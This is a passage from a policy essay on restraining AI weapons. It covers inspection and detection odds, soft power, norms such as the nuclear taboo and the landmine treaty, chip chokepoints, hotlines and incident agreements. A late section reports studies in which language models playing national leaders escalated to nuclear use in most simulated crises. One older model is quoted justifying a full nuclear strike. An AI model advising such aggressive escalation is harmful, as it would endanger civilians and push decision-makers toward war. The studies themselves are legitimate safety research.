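Faster AI progress can move an agreement down this table. If better methods each year halve the computing needed to train a dangerous model, a hidden stock of chips that takes 12 months to train one today would take 6 months next year and 3 the year after. The chance of detection would fall from 93 to 49 per cent in two years, even if inspections stayed as effective. The parties could compensate by looking harder or by allowing fewer chips outside inspection, but both would expose more secrets, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

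The calculation is probably too optimistic about long violations, because a project that escapes notice one month is likely to escape it the next. Suppose half of all cheats hide well and face a 2 per cent chance of detection each month, while the other half are careless and face 38 per cent. The average chance of detection in the first month is still 20 per cent, but the chance of catching a 12-month violation falls to about 61 per cent, and most of the cheats who escape are the careful ones.

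AI might also help the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two states could use an AI system they both trust to examine secret material and report only whether it complies with the agreement. That could ease the trade-off between transparency and security, even for weapon software, but the states would first have to trust the AI.

### What has to follow detection

The other parties also need time to respond. If they take two months to agree on a response and carry it out, they have an 89 per cent chance of detecting a 12-month violation in time, which means within its first 10 months. For a 3-month violation, which they would have to detect in its first month, the chance is only 20 per cent. Members can save time by agreeing on the early steps in advance. They might demand access within a week, suspend chip sales if the suspected state refuses, and free the other parties from the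 limit if it still does not comply.

Baker and colleagues note that members could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Otherwise a cheating state could keep inspectors out until it had finished. But Iraq refused access for reasons other than cheating, and the consequences were disastrous. A suspected state should therefore be able to offer another form of proof, such as a visit by inspectors from a country it trusts, before the others impose serious penalties.

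Limits on weapon autonomy call for a different response, because the first clear evidence of a violation may be an attack. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology falls in the dead zone. A rule against autonomous attacks near a border would be easier to check than a rule against owning drones capable of them, though other states could respond only after the damage was done.

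## Using attraction, norms and trade ties

Inspectors cannot reliably check how autonomous a weapon is, so a limit on autonomy will last only while governments want it. A state can try to influence what other governments want by making itself attractive, by promoting norms about which weapons are acceptable, or by trading with them. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct that affects behavior even without enforcement. These methods cost much less than an arms build-up, but they tend to be slow, and they leave the decision to the other government.

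### What counts as soft power

The political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the term soft power in 1990, when many Americans thought their country was in decline. In a 2025 interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, he recalled adding up American military and economic strength and deciding that the total left out the country's ability to get others to want what it wanted, through attraction instead of coercion or payment. Nye traced this ability to a country's culture, values and policies.

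An alliance needs fewer soldiers to hold it together when its members want to belong. His example is the Cold War. The United States did little when France left NATO's integrated military structures, but the Soviet Union sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when they tried to liberalise.

*Propaganda Isn't the Way*, Nye's article in the International Herald Tribune, treats economic rewards and threats as hard power, along with military force, although many people count aid and trade as soft power. A government that owns a powerful AI model for diagnosing disease is using attraction if it gives the model away and foreigners come to admire the country. It is using economic rewards if it supplies the model only to countries that sign its treaty, and coercion if it threatens to cut off their hospitals' access.

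The Duck of Minerva blog post *What's the Matter with Soft Power?* (2025) objects that "hard" and "soft" confuse the kind of resource with the way a state uses it. Armed forces can attract allies, and cultural resources can be used to coerce. This is a good reason to classify each action by how it is supposed to work. Payment may stop working when the money runs out, and a threatened customer will look for another supplier.

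### From attraction to policy

A government whose voters trust a foreign country may find it easier to join that country's treaty, to refrain from buying weapons against it, or to share technology with it. *In Search of Soft Power* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi, 2012) divides the process into six stages:

1. One state sends a message to people in another.
2. At least one relevant audience receives it.
3. People there discuss what it means.
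4. Their views or priorities change.
5. If they care about the issue, the change alters the political costs and benefits for their leaders.
6. The leaders change their policy.

If each stage had an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole process would succeed only 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶).

Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Kelly Matush tested the early stages in 2021. They studied 86 visits by 15 leaders from nine countries to 38 host countries, all made while the polling company Gallup was interviewing people there. They compared the answers of people interviewed in the five days before a visit began with those of people interviewed in the five days after, 32,456 people in all. Gallup had not planned its interviews around the visits, so the two groups should otherwise have been much alike.

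Approval of the visiting leader rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points, about two-fifths of its usual change over a year. The rise lasted up to about 20 days. Visits had no effect where the researchers could not confirm media coverage of public events. Excluding visits that came with aid, business deals or threats hardly changed the result, so attraction probably explains it better than payment. But arms negotiations last much longer than 20 days, and people who approve of a foreign leader may still want weapons for protection against that leader's country.

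Goldsmith and Horiuchi's 2012 study covers the later stages. They ranked 58 countries by what people there thought of American foreign policy in 2002 and 2003, then looked at three decisions that the US government cared about.

| Decision in 2003 | 29 countries with less favourable opinion | 29 countries with more favourable opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 21% | 55% |
| Had an agreement in force shielding Americans from the International Criminal Court | 10% | 31% |
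| Voted with the United States on important UN resolutions | 52% of votes | 51% of votes |

Opinion seems to have mattered most where the public was paying attention. Newspapers outside the United States published about ten times as many articles on the Iraq war as on the court, and usually more than twenty times as many as on the General Assembly. After Goldsmith and Horiuchi allowed for alliances, American aid and other influences, opinion still had a large effect on decisions to send troops but small effects on the other two decisions.

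Washington, for example, offered Turkey a large financial package in return for help with the invasion of Iraq, and Turkish leaders were willing. But 66 per cent of Turks thought American foreign policy had a negative effect on their country, and in March 2003 parliament refused to let American troops use Turkey as a base. Spain and the Netherlands sent troops even though opinion there was also strongly negative. Robert Keohane and Peter Katzenstein had found that anti-American views had no effect on a range of diplomatic issues. Goldsmith and Horiuchi think one reason is that Keohane and Katzenstein's list of Iraq war supporters included countries that had sent no troops.

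The Iraq result is only partly encouraging for someone who wants fewer weapons, because foreign goodwill helped the United States gather troops for an invasion. Soft power helps a country get what it wants, so it will reduce the use of AI weapons only if the country wants that. The UN result is discouraging too, because votes on autonomous weapons, like most General Assembly votes, attract little public attention, and a government can therefore vote against its citizens' views with almost no consequences.

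### The nuclear taboo

A norm can restrain a government that does not admire the people promoting it. The best-known example is that no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States also held back against enemies without nuclear weapons. It did not use them in Vietnam, even though it lost more than 58,000 soldiers and then the war. She thinks that American leaders had come to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable, or at least knew that others did. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo, which suggests that it constrained them.

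Military and diplomatic concerns could be enough to explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, even without a taboo. A group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that tactical nuclear weapons would bring little military advantage there, and the US government also worried about how China and the Soviet Union would respond. Tannenwald's evidence from government records makes it likely that the norm had some influence, but nobody can say how much.

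In a 2013 experiment, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how firmly the American public holds the norm against using nuclear weapons. They asked people to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons. When each had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did.

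Sagan and Valentino followed this in 2017 with a survey about an imaginary war against Iran. Americans chose between an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the nuclear attack, and 48 per cent did when the civilian death toll was 2 million.

These experiments are strong evidence that much of the public would abandon the norm for a military advantage, but weaker evidence that a president would, since a president would hear objections from allies and generals and have to live with the decision. Tannenwald's argument also depends less on what voters believe than on what leaders think they can justify.

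A taboo on AI weapons would be harder to build than the one on nuclear weapons. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but people in a village hit by a drone may never learn whether a person or a computer chose the target, so nobody would know whom to condemn. A taboo on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be clearer, since a government could publicly promise that a person will always decide, and few generals would feel they had lost something useful.

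### The landmine treaty

Campaigners created a norm against landmines much more quickly. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to restrict the use of mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Norway, Austria, South Africa and other middle powers supported him. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, but the negotiators refused, and 122 states signed the ban in December 1997.

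The campaigners could point to farmers and children maimed by mines long after wars ended, and to a Red Cross study, written with military experts, that questioned the value of mines in battle. Treaty members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The norm also influenced some countries that never joined. The United States, for example, exported no anti-personnel mines for many years and used almost none. Russia, however, ignored the norm and laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

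The treaty's limits became clear when some members felt threatened. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving it because of the danger from Russia. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, which could not legally complete a withdrawal while at war, said it was suspending the treaty.

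Norway also borders Russia and stayed, so a dangerous neighbour does not always make a government leave. But most of the treaty's 160 or so members had never expected an invasion and lost little by giving up mines. The decisions of the few members that came to fear an attack are better evidence of how strong the norm is than the long compliance of the rest.

The campaign against autonomous weapons has copied much of the Ottawa method. The Kroc Institute counts more than 120 countries and over 250 civil society groups in favour of a treaty. Shortly before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, but the conference did not grant it. Diplomats in the 1990s could meet mine victims, and today's campaigners have no equivalent group to introduce to them. Armies also value drones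 far more than they valued mines.

### Public opinion on autonomous weapons

In a survey of 28 countries by the polling company Ipsos for Stop Killer Robots in the winter of 2020–21, 61 per cent of people opposed the use of these weapons and 21 per cent supported it. India was the clearest exception. Stop Killer Robots paid for the survey and wants a ban. The figures may also no longer hold, because the war in Ukraine has since made military drones much more familiar.

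The opposition also depends on what people think the weapons can do. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans were more willing to accept autonomous weapons when he described them as an effective way to protect American troops. In a larger experiment in 2024, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they expected the machines to make more mistakes than human-controlled weapons. Concern for the dignity of the people killed mattered much less.

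This resembles the findings on nuclear weapons, where people's dislike of the weapons also gave way when they were more effective. A campaign against AI weapons that is based on their current unreliability will lose support as they improve. An argument about who controls them would last longer, because better software cannot replace soldiers' ability to refuse an unlawful order.

### When a supplier refuses

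Companies can limit AI weapons by refusing to supply them. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to help the Pentagon analyse drone video. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department in 2026 was more serious. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the department wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, so the company's objection to them was conditional.

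On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks. It said its contract contained similar limits, but critics doubted these would bind a department allowed to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court.

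The case shows that one refusal can achieve little when the customer has other suppliers. A refusal can still delay a project while the customer changes systems. This one also put autonomous weapons on front pages, and public opinion has the most influence on policy when an issue is that prominent.

The Pentagon's supporters argued that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how to defend the country. They have a point, especially since a company could one day refuse for worse reasons. Refusals also mainly restrain countries where companies can safely defy the government. A Chinese developer that publicly rejected an army contract would take a much greater risk, so Beijing could reasonably expect to benefit when American companies refuse. A law or treaty could apply the same limit to every supplier.

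### Trade and war

Trade may prevent war because countries that trade heavily with each other lose more by fighting, and because merchants have reason to press for peace. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that, between 1950 and 1985, pairs of states that depended more on trade with each other had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri had earlier found that extensive trade ties made disputes more likely between 1870 and 1938.

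The disagreement is partly about cause and effect. States that expect to fight may trade less, which would make trade appear to prevent conflict even if it had no effect. When Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny accounted for this in 2004, the effect of trade on conflict disappeared. In 2008, Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, while a country's trade with the rest of the world made such a war more likely, because the country depended less on any single partner.

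Dale Copeland argues that leaders care most about the trade they expect in future. On this view, trade keeps the peace while both sides expect it to continue and becomes dangerous when one expects to lose it. Japan, for example, bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off supplies in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Russia is a difficult case for anyone who trusts trade to prevent war. It supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and invaded Ukraine the next year. Moscow may have thought that Europe was too dependent on Russian gas to respond.

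Nye (1990), in *Soft Power*, warned that interdependence "does not mean harmony". It is often uneven, and the less vulnerable side can use the relationship as a source of power. In one peaceful example, France restricted Japanese cars to 3 per cent of its market for years. Japanese companies then built factories in other European countries that could export to France. This investment changed what France had to gain, and it dropped the restriction.

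### Chips, minerals and leverage

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how states can use economic ties as weapons. Many global networks run through a few central points. A state with legal power over one of these points can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). After the September 2001 attacks, American officials used data from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks under European sanctions and American pressure.

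AI chips have similar chokepoints. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. This probably slowed Chinese AI, but it also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips, and American leverage shrinks as they make progress.

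Export controls can secure restraint only if the target knows what it must do to get them lifted. Washington has not publicly offered to ease them in return for limits on AI weapons, but has asked for money instead. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain sales to China, and President Trump set the share at 25 per cent for the more powerful H200 chip. A government seeking limits could have asked China for something in return, such as notice of very large training runs.

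China has chokepoints too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the motors of drones and many other weapons, and in 2025 it restricted their export. After Trump and Xi Jinping met that October, each side suspended some of its restrictions for a year. Mutual vulnerability therefore produced a truce, but it covered trade and not weapons. Both countries have since tried to find other suppliers, and if they succeed, each will have less to lose from a confrontation.

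### Offers to share AI's benefits

A government might give up racing in return for a share of what AI produces. How large the share would have to be depends on the payoffs in the original prisoner's dilemma, where racing gained a state 1 point if its rival held back and 2 if its rival raced. Suppose other countries give each rival AI benefits worth *b* while it holds back, and that *p* is the probability that the other rival also holds back.

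- Holding back is worth 3*p* + *b*.
- Racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*.
- Holding back is better when *p* > 2 − *b*.

If the benefits offered for holding back are worth 1 or less, racing is at least as good for a state whatever its rival does. At 1.5, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Above 2, it should hold back whatever its rival does. Both rivals need the offer, because a state that receives nothing still does better by racing.

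This is payment in Nye's sense, with the usual weakness that donors must be able to see whether the recipient is keeping its side of the bargain. Shared technology can also help a weapons programme. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, an AI model that Meta released for anyone to download. Giving countries access to finished services, such as medical diagnosis, is safer than giving them chips, but it leaves them more dependent on the donor.

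The offers that governments made in 2025 and 2026 had other purposes.

| Who | What they offered | What the provider could gain | Weakness for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Complete packages of chips, models and software under an export programme of July 2025, and large chip sales to the Gulf states | Customers, and less room for Chinese technology | Washington can change the export rules |
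| China | Models that anyone can download, training for developing countries, and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai | Influence over standards, and a reputation for openness | Less access to the best chips, and doubts about censorship |
| Middle powers | Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest launched in Paris in 2025 with $400 million; Switzerland's open Apertus model; an Indian summit in 2026 that called for wider access | More independence from both large powers | Far less money and computing power |

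As announced, none of these offers required the recipient to limit its AI weapons. The American offer probably has the greatest practical value and gives Washington the most leverage, since data centres need new chips and support. China cannot take back a model someone has already downloaded, which gives it less leverage but may win it more goodwill, because the user has less to fear. The $400 million for Current AI is less than 1 per cent of the $46 billion the Pentagon requested for computing infrastructure in 2027.

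Middle powers have more influence when they use their control over things other countries need. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control essential steps in making chips. Together they could offer reliable supplies to countries that accept limits on AI weapons, and they would be more convincing as neutral suppliers than the United States or China. So far, the Netherlands and Japan have instead aligned many of their export controls with those of the United States. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, which makes it hard for them to impose conditions on the United States.

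### Credibility and threatened leaders

Attraction fails when a government's conduct contradicts its message. When a Chinese foreign minister wanted more soft power, Nye's advice was to settle China's territorial disputes first. He told the Harvard Kennedy School that a Confucius Institute in New Delhi does little good if Chinese soldiers are killing Indian soldiers on the border. The same applies to AI weapons. China says it favours a binding treaty under the right conditions, but at a 2025 exercise it displayed four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, as the Kroc Institute notes. The United States promotes responsible use while opposing binding rules and asking Congress for tens of billions of dollars for drones.

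Advertising does little to improve a country's image when people abroad object to its policies. In 2003 less than 15 per cent of people in Turkey, Indonesia, Pakistan and Jordan had a favourable opinion of the United States, according to excerpts from Nye in Martin Kramer's *Session 7* (2026), a set of course readings. The US government made television advertisements showing how well American Muslims lived, but they had little effect, and critics said viewers cared more about American policy in the region. Secret propaganda is riskier. When the press revealed a Pentagon proposal for covert propaganda missions in friendly countries, Nye warned in the International Herald Tribune that the proposal was bad news for American soft power.

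A government also cannot fully control the ideas it spreads. Saudi Arabia's rulers promoted Wahhabism, a strict form of Islam, partly to satisfy their clerics. Radicals who drew on it then tried to overthrow the rulers. Likewise, if a state teaches the world to distrust AI weapons, its own voters may oppose the interceptors it needs for air defence.

Nye wrote that soft power "depends on willing receivers". Leaders who expect an invasion are seldom willing. Finland and the Baltic states shared the values behind the landmine treaty but left it anyway. A dictator may not care what his people think of a foreign country, or may be able to stop them from hearing about it. Goldsmith and Horiuchi found no sign that public opinion mattered more in democracies, but they studied too few countries to be confident.

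Even successful efforts can take decades. Nye points out that democracy needed about forty years to take root in South Korea, an ally that hosted American troops. Attraction can also fade quickly. He described American soft power as cyclical, falling with the wars in Vietnam and Iraq and recovering afterwards. He expected another fall after the second Trump administration threatened to take Greenland and dismantled the US aid agency. When an earthquake struck Myanmar in 2025, China sent help at once, while the United States had almost no presence.

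Cheap AI weapons can spread within a year or two, so a government under immediate threat cannot rely on soft power for its defence. Governments can still use soft power when they have more time, for instance to win over countries that have not yet decided whether to buy autonomous weapons.

### Measuring whether it works

A government should first choose the decision it wants to influence, such as whether a neighbour buys autonomous drones for their common border. It can then check each stage of its effort separately.

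| Stage | What to measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | How many people in the target country have heard of the proposal | Followers and clicks from people who already agreed |
| Opinion changes | Answers to the same question before and after, there and in a similar country without the campaign | An unrelated event in the news |
| The issue matters | Whether voters and legislators raise it without a prompt | Polite answers to a pollster |
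| The government acts | Cancelled orders, refused exports, access for inspectors | Speeches and non-binding declarations |

Small polls are of little use for measuring a campaign's effect on public opinion. Suppose 40 per cent of people approve of a country and a campaign raises the figure by 2.3 points, the average effect of a leader's visit. The difference between two polls of 1,000 people each has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so the polls would probably miss the change. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, a government would need to interview about 7,100 people before the campaign and 7,100 after it. It should repeat the survey a few months later, because the effect of a visit lasted only about three weeks.

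Success at one stage also helps locate a failure at the next. If the neighbour's people have become friendlier and started to talk about the drones, but their government still buys them, more broadcasts and student exchanges will probably not help. Its leaders may be responding to the forces across the border, and moving some of those forces back would be a better test of whether the leaders can be reassured.

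## Keeping a crisis from escalating

Confidence-building measures such as hotlines, notice of tests and rules for ships that meet at sea can make an accidental war less likely, even if rivals keep all their AI weapons. Each side can often see whether the other is following them. These measures help most when neither government wants to fight, and do little to stop a government that has already decided to attack.

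### How AI could turn an incident into a war

AI can shorten the time leaders have to think. In October 1962 President Kennedy had almost two weeks to settle the Cuban missile crisis, and he used that time to move away from the air strikes that several advisers first recommended. A drone swarm could cross a border in minutes. A commander who expects the enemy's software to react at once has a reason to let his own act without his approval.

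AI also makes signals harder to read. Governments often show resolve or restraint by how they move their forces. If an uncrewed ship turns towards a rival's coast, observers can't tell whether an admiral ordered the turn, a program chose it or a sensor failed. The owner can excuse a deliberate provocation as a software fault.

Automated systems can escalate a crisis by reacting to each other. Suppose one side's software sends 1.2 drones for every drone it detects, and the other side's sends 1.1. Each full exchange multiplies the numbers by 1.32, so ten exchanges multiply them by 16. If the second side sent only 0.8 drones for each one detected, the factor would be 0.96 and the numbers would slowly fall. One side can therefore stop the escalation by programming its software to send fewer drones, but it has to accept being outnumbered for a while.

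On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones stock index briefly fell by about 9 per cent, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another, and then recovered most of the loss. A five-second halt in one futures market helped to end the fall. Two armies using AI weapons have no equivalent of an exchange that could impose such a pause, so they would have to agree on one beforehand.

### Do operators defer to machines?

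Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered them advice from an AI system or a human analyst and let them change their answers. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to defer to it. Those with the least experience tended to distrust it slightly, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

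*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group judged AI more accurately and deferred to it less, which suggests that training helps. However, participants in an experiment don't have to decide whether a real missile is on its way. According to the paper, automation bias is only one of the risks, since senior commanders may adopt a flawed system even if its operators show no bias.

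Operators can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine's data. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending to attack, although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing.

### War games played by language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes nuclear crisis simulations at King's College London. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear moves had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made them more aggressive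 than the model had chosen, and only that model was told of the accident.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 out of 21. A single move by either side is enough for a game to count. The figure also appears to include every move above a certain level of escalation, and two of those higher levels are only threats. In one game, Claude's written reasoning described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". The 95 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of games that involved a nuclear strike. The paper gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made much milder nuclear signals, such as alerts.

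Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides when it played against a copy of itself. The table gives the share of those 14 times that it reached each level.

| Highest level reached, at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
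| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its choice of a slightly lower level. Deadlines raised GPT-5.2's median peak from 175 to 900 on an escalation scale that ends at 1,000. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, and rivals de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves.

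These games cannot show what governments would do. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that made the more aggressive move gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The models had no voters, generals or families to consider. They also had no private line to explain an accident, so the games did not test whether a hotline would have helped. Twenty-one games are too few for firm percentages, and developers have since released newer models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English and asks whether other languages would produce more restraint.

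The results are more useful as a warning about AI advice. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but armed forces already use AI to support decisions. An AI adviser that is cautious in calm conditions but aggressive before a deadline would be most dangerous when a leader had the least time to question it.

Earlier studies found similar results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) tested five older language models by having them run eight fictional countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. One model without the usual safety training explained a full nuclear attack by saying, "I just want to have peace in the world."

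Only a study with human players can show how far the models differ from people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same two-move crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but how aggressive they were depended on the model and on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or only asked for a decision. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds. Payne's summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than the humans makes the result sound more uniform than it was.

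### Hotlines and incident notices

Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The line carried text, which gave both sides time to translate and think. Its operators exchanged test messages every hour.

The line proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft were flying to the area to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

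Governments can also keep a crisis from escalating by routinely notifying each other of incidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. Governments would first have to decide which AI incidents to report. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents before the two countries could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants both countries' leaders to be told quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command.

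The threshold for reporting incidents matters. If each country reported 1,000 minor faults a year, the other's duty officers would read almost three a day and might overlook a serious one. If countries reported only incidents that caused deaths, a warning about an AI agent loose in a power grid would come too late.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft routinely harassed each other. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying close to an American aircraft carrier. In May 1972 the US Navy Secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow. Its main rules were simple:

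1. Ships that watch the other side's ships keep a safe distance from them.
2. Crews do not simulate attacks on the other side's ships by aiming guns or missile launchers, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
3. Aircraft do not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
4. Ships use agreed signals to show what they are about to do.
5. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
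6. Naval attachés exchange information about incidents, and the two navies meet every year.

Serious incidents became much less common. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the American and Soviet fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without fighting, although fear of nuclear war also gave them a strong reason to be careful.

The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, so neither navy lost strength by signing. It needed no inspectors, because crews could see violations from their own decks. Both navies sailed all over the world and could harass each other equally, so each gained from the other's restraint. The yearly meetings let officers settle complaints in private, without politicians having to defend their country's honour.

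The agreement could not settle who had the right to be in a particular place. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The United States and China have a similar problem. They agreed on voluntary rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Rules of conduct work badly when one side uses the danger to get what it wants. China objects to American surveillance near its coast, and dangerous intercepts make that surveillance riskier.

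### Rules for drones and uncrewed ships

The 1972 agreement defines aircraft as "manned" and warships as having a crew, so it does not cover drones. Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft in 2021. Its rules would have to be more exact. In 1972, American negotiators refused to set a minimum distance between ships and left it to captains' judgement, but autonomous craft would have to be programmed with a specific distance. The parties could, for example, keep uncrewed aircraft two kilometres apart and have them turn right when they meet head-on. They would also have to agree on how to mark uncrewed craft and who may pick up the wreckage.

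Governments may respond less strongly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crew. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion. Erik Lin-Greenberg found that human players in war games retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

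That restraint could also encourage more attacks on drones. If losing a drone is one fifth as likely to start a war as losing a crewed aircraft, but happens ten times as often, the total risk of war doubles.

### Notice of tests and exercises

Advance notice keeps a rival from mistaking a test for an attack. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Similar notice for AI weapons could give the time and place of a swarm test, the number of craft and whether they carried explosives. It would not have to describe the craft's software, so it would avoid most of the trade-off between transparency and security that makes inspections difficult.

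The notice also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia and other countries about a scientific rocket before launching it in January 1995, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase before the alarm passed.

States can also design an exercise to stay below a threshold. European rules require a state to invite observers to an exercise of 13,000 troops or more, and in 2017 Russia declared 12,700 for a large exercise with Belarus. A rule that counts only troops would miss a swarm of 5,000 drones run by 200 people, so notices about AI weapons would have to count machines as well.

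### Human control of nuclear launch

A promise of human control can cover every step towards a nuclear launch or only the last. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said that humans would control every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement by President Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 was narrower, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under that wording, AI could still filter the radar data, estimate the chance that an attack was under way and draft the options. A president with ten minutes to decide would still make the decision, but almost everything he knew about the possible attack would come from software.

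In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted non-binding resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it.

Governments can make human control more meaningful by giving leaders more time to decide, as secure submarines do. Governments could also require warnings from two different kinds of sensor that share no software before officers present launch options to the president.

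### What the United States and China have agreed

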